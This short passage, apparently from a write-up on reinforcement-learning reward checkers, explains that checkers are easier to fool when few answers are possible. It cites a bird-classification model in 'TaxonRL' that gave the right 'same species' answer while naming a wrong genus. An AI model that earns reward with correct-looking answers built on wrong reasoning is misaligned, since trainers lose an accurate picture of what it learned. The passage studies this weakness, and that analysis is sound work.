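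A patent checker is harder to fool in this way because it compares the answer with one known code out of 500, though it still doesn't check the justification. Checkers are easier to fool when there are few possible answers. For example, the bird model in *TaxonRL* sometimes correctly answered "same species" while naming a wrong genus, and rewarding only the final answer would have given those rollouts full credit.
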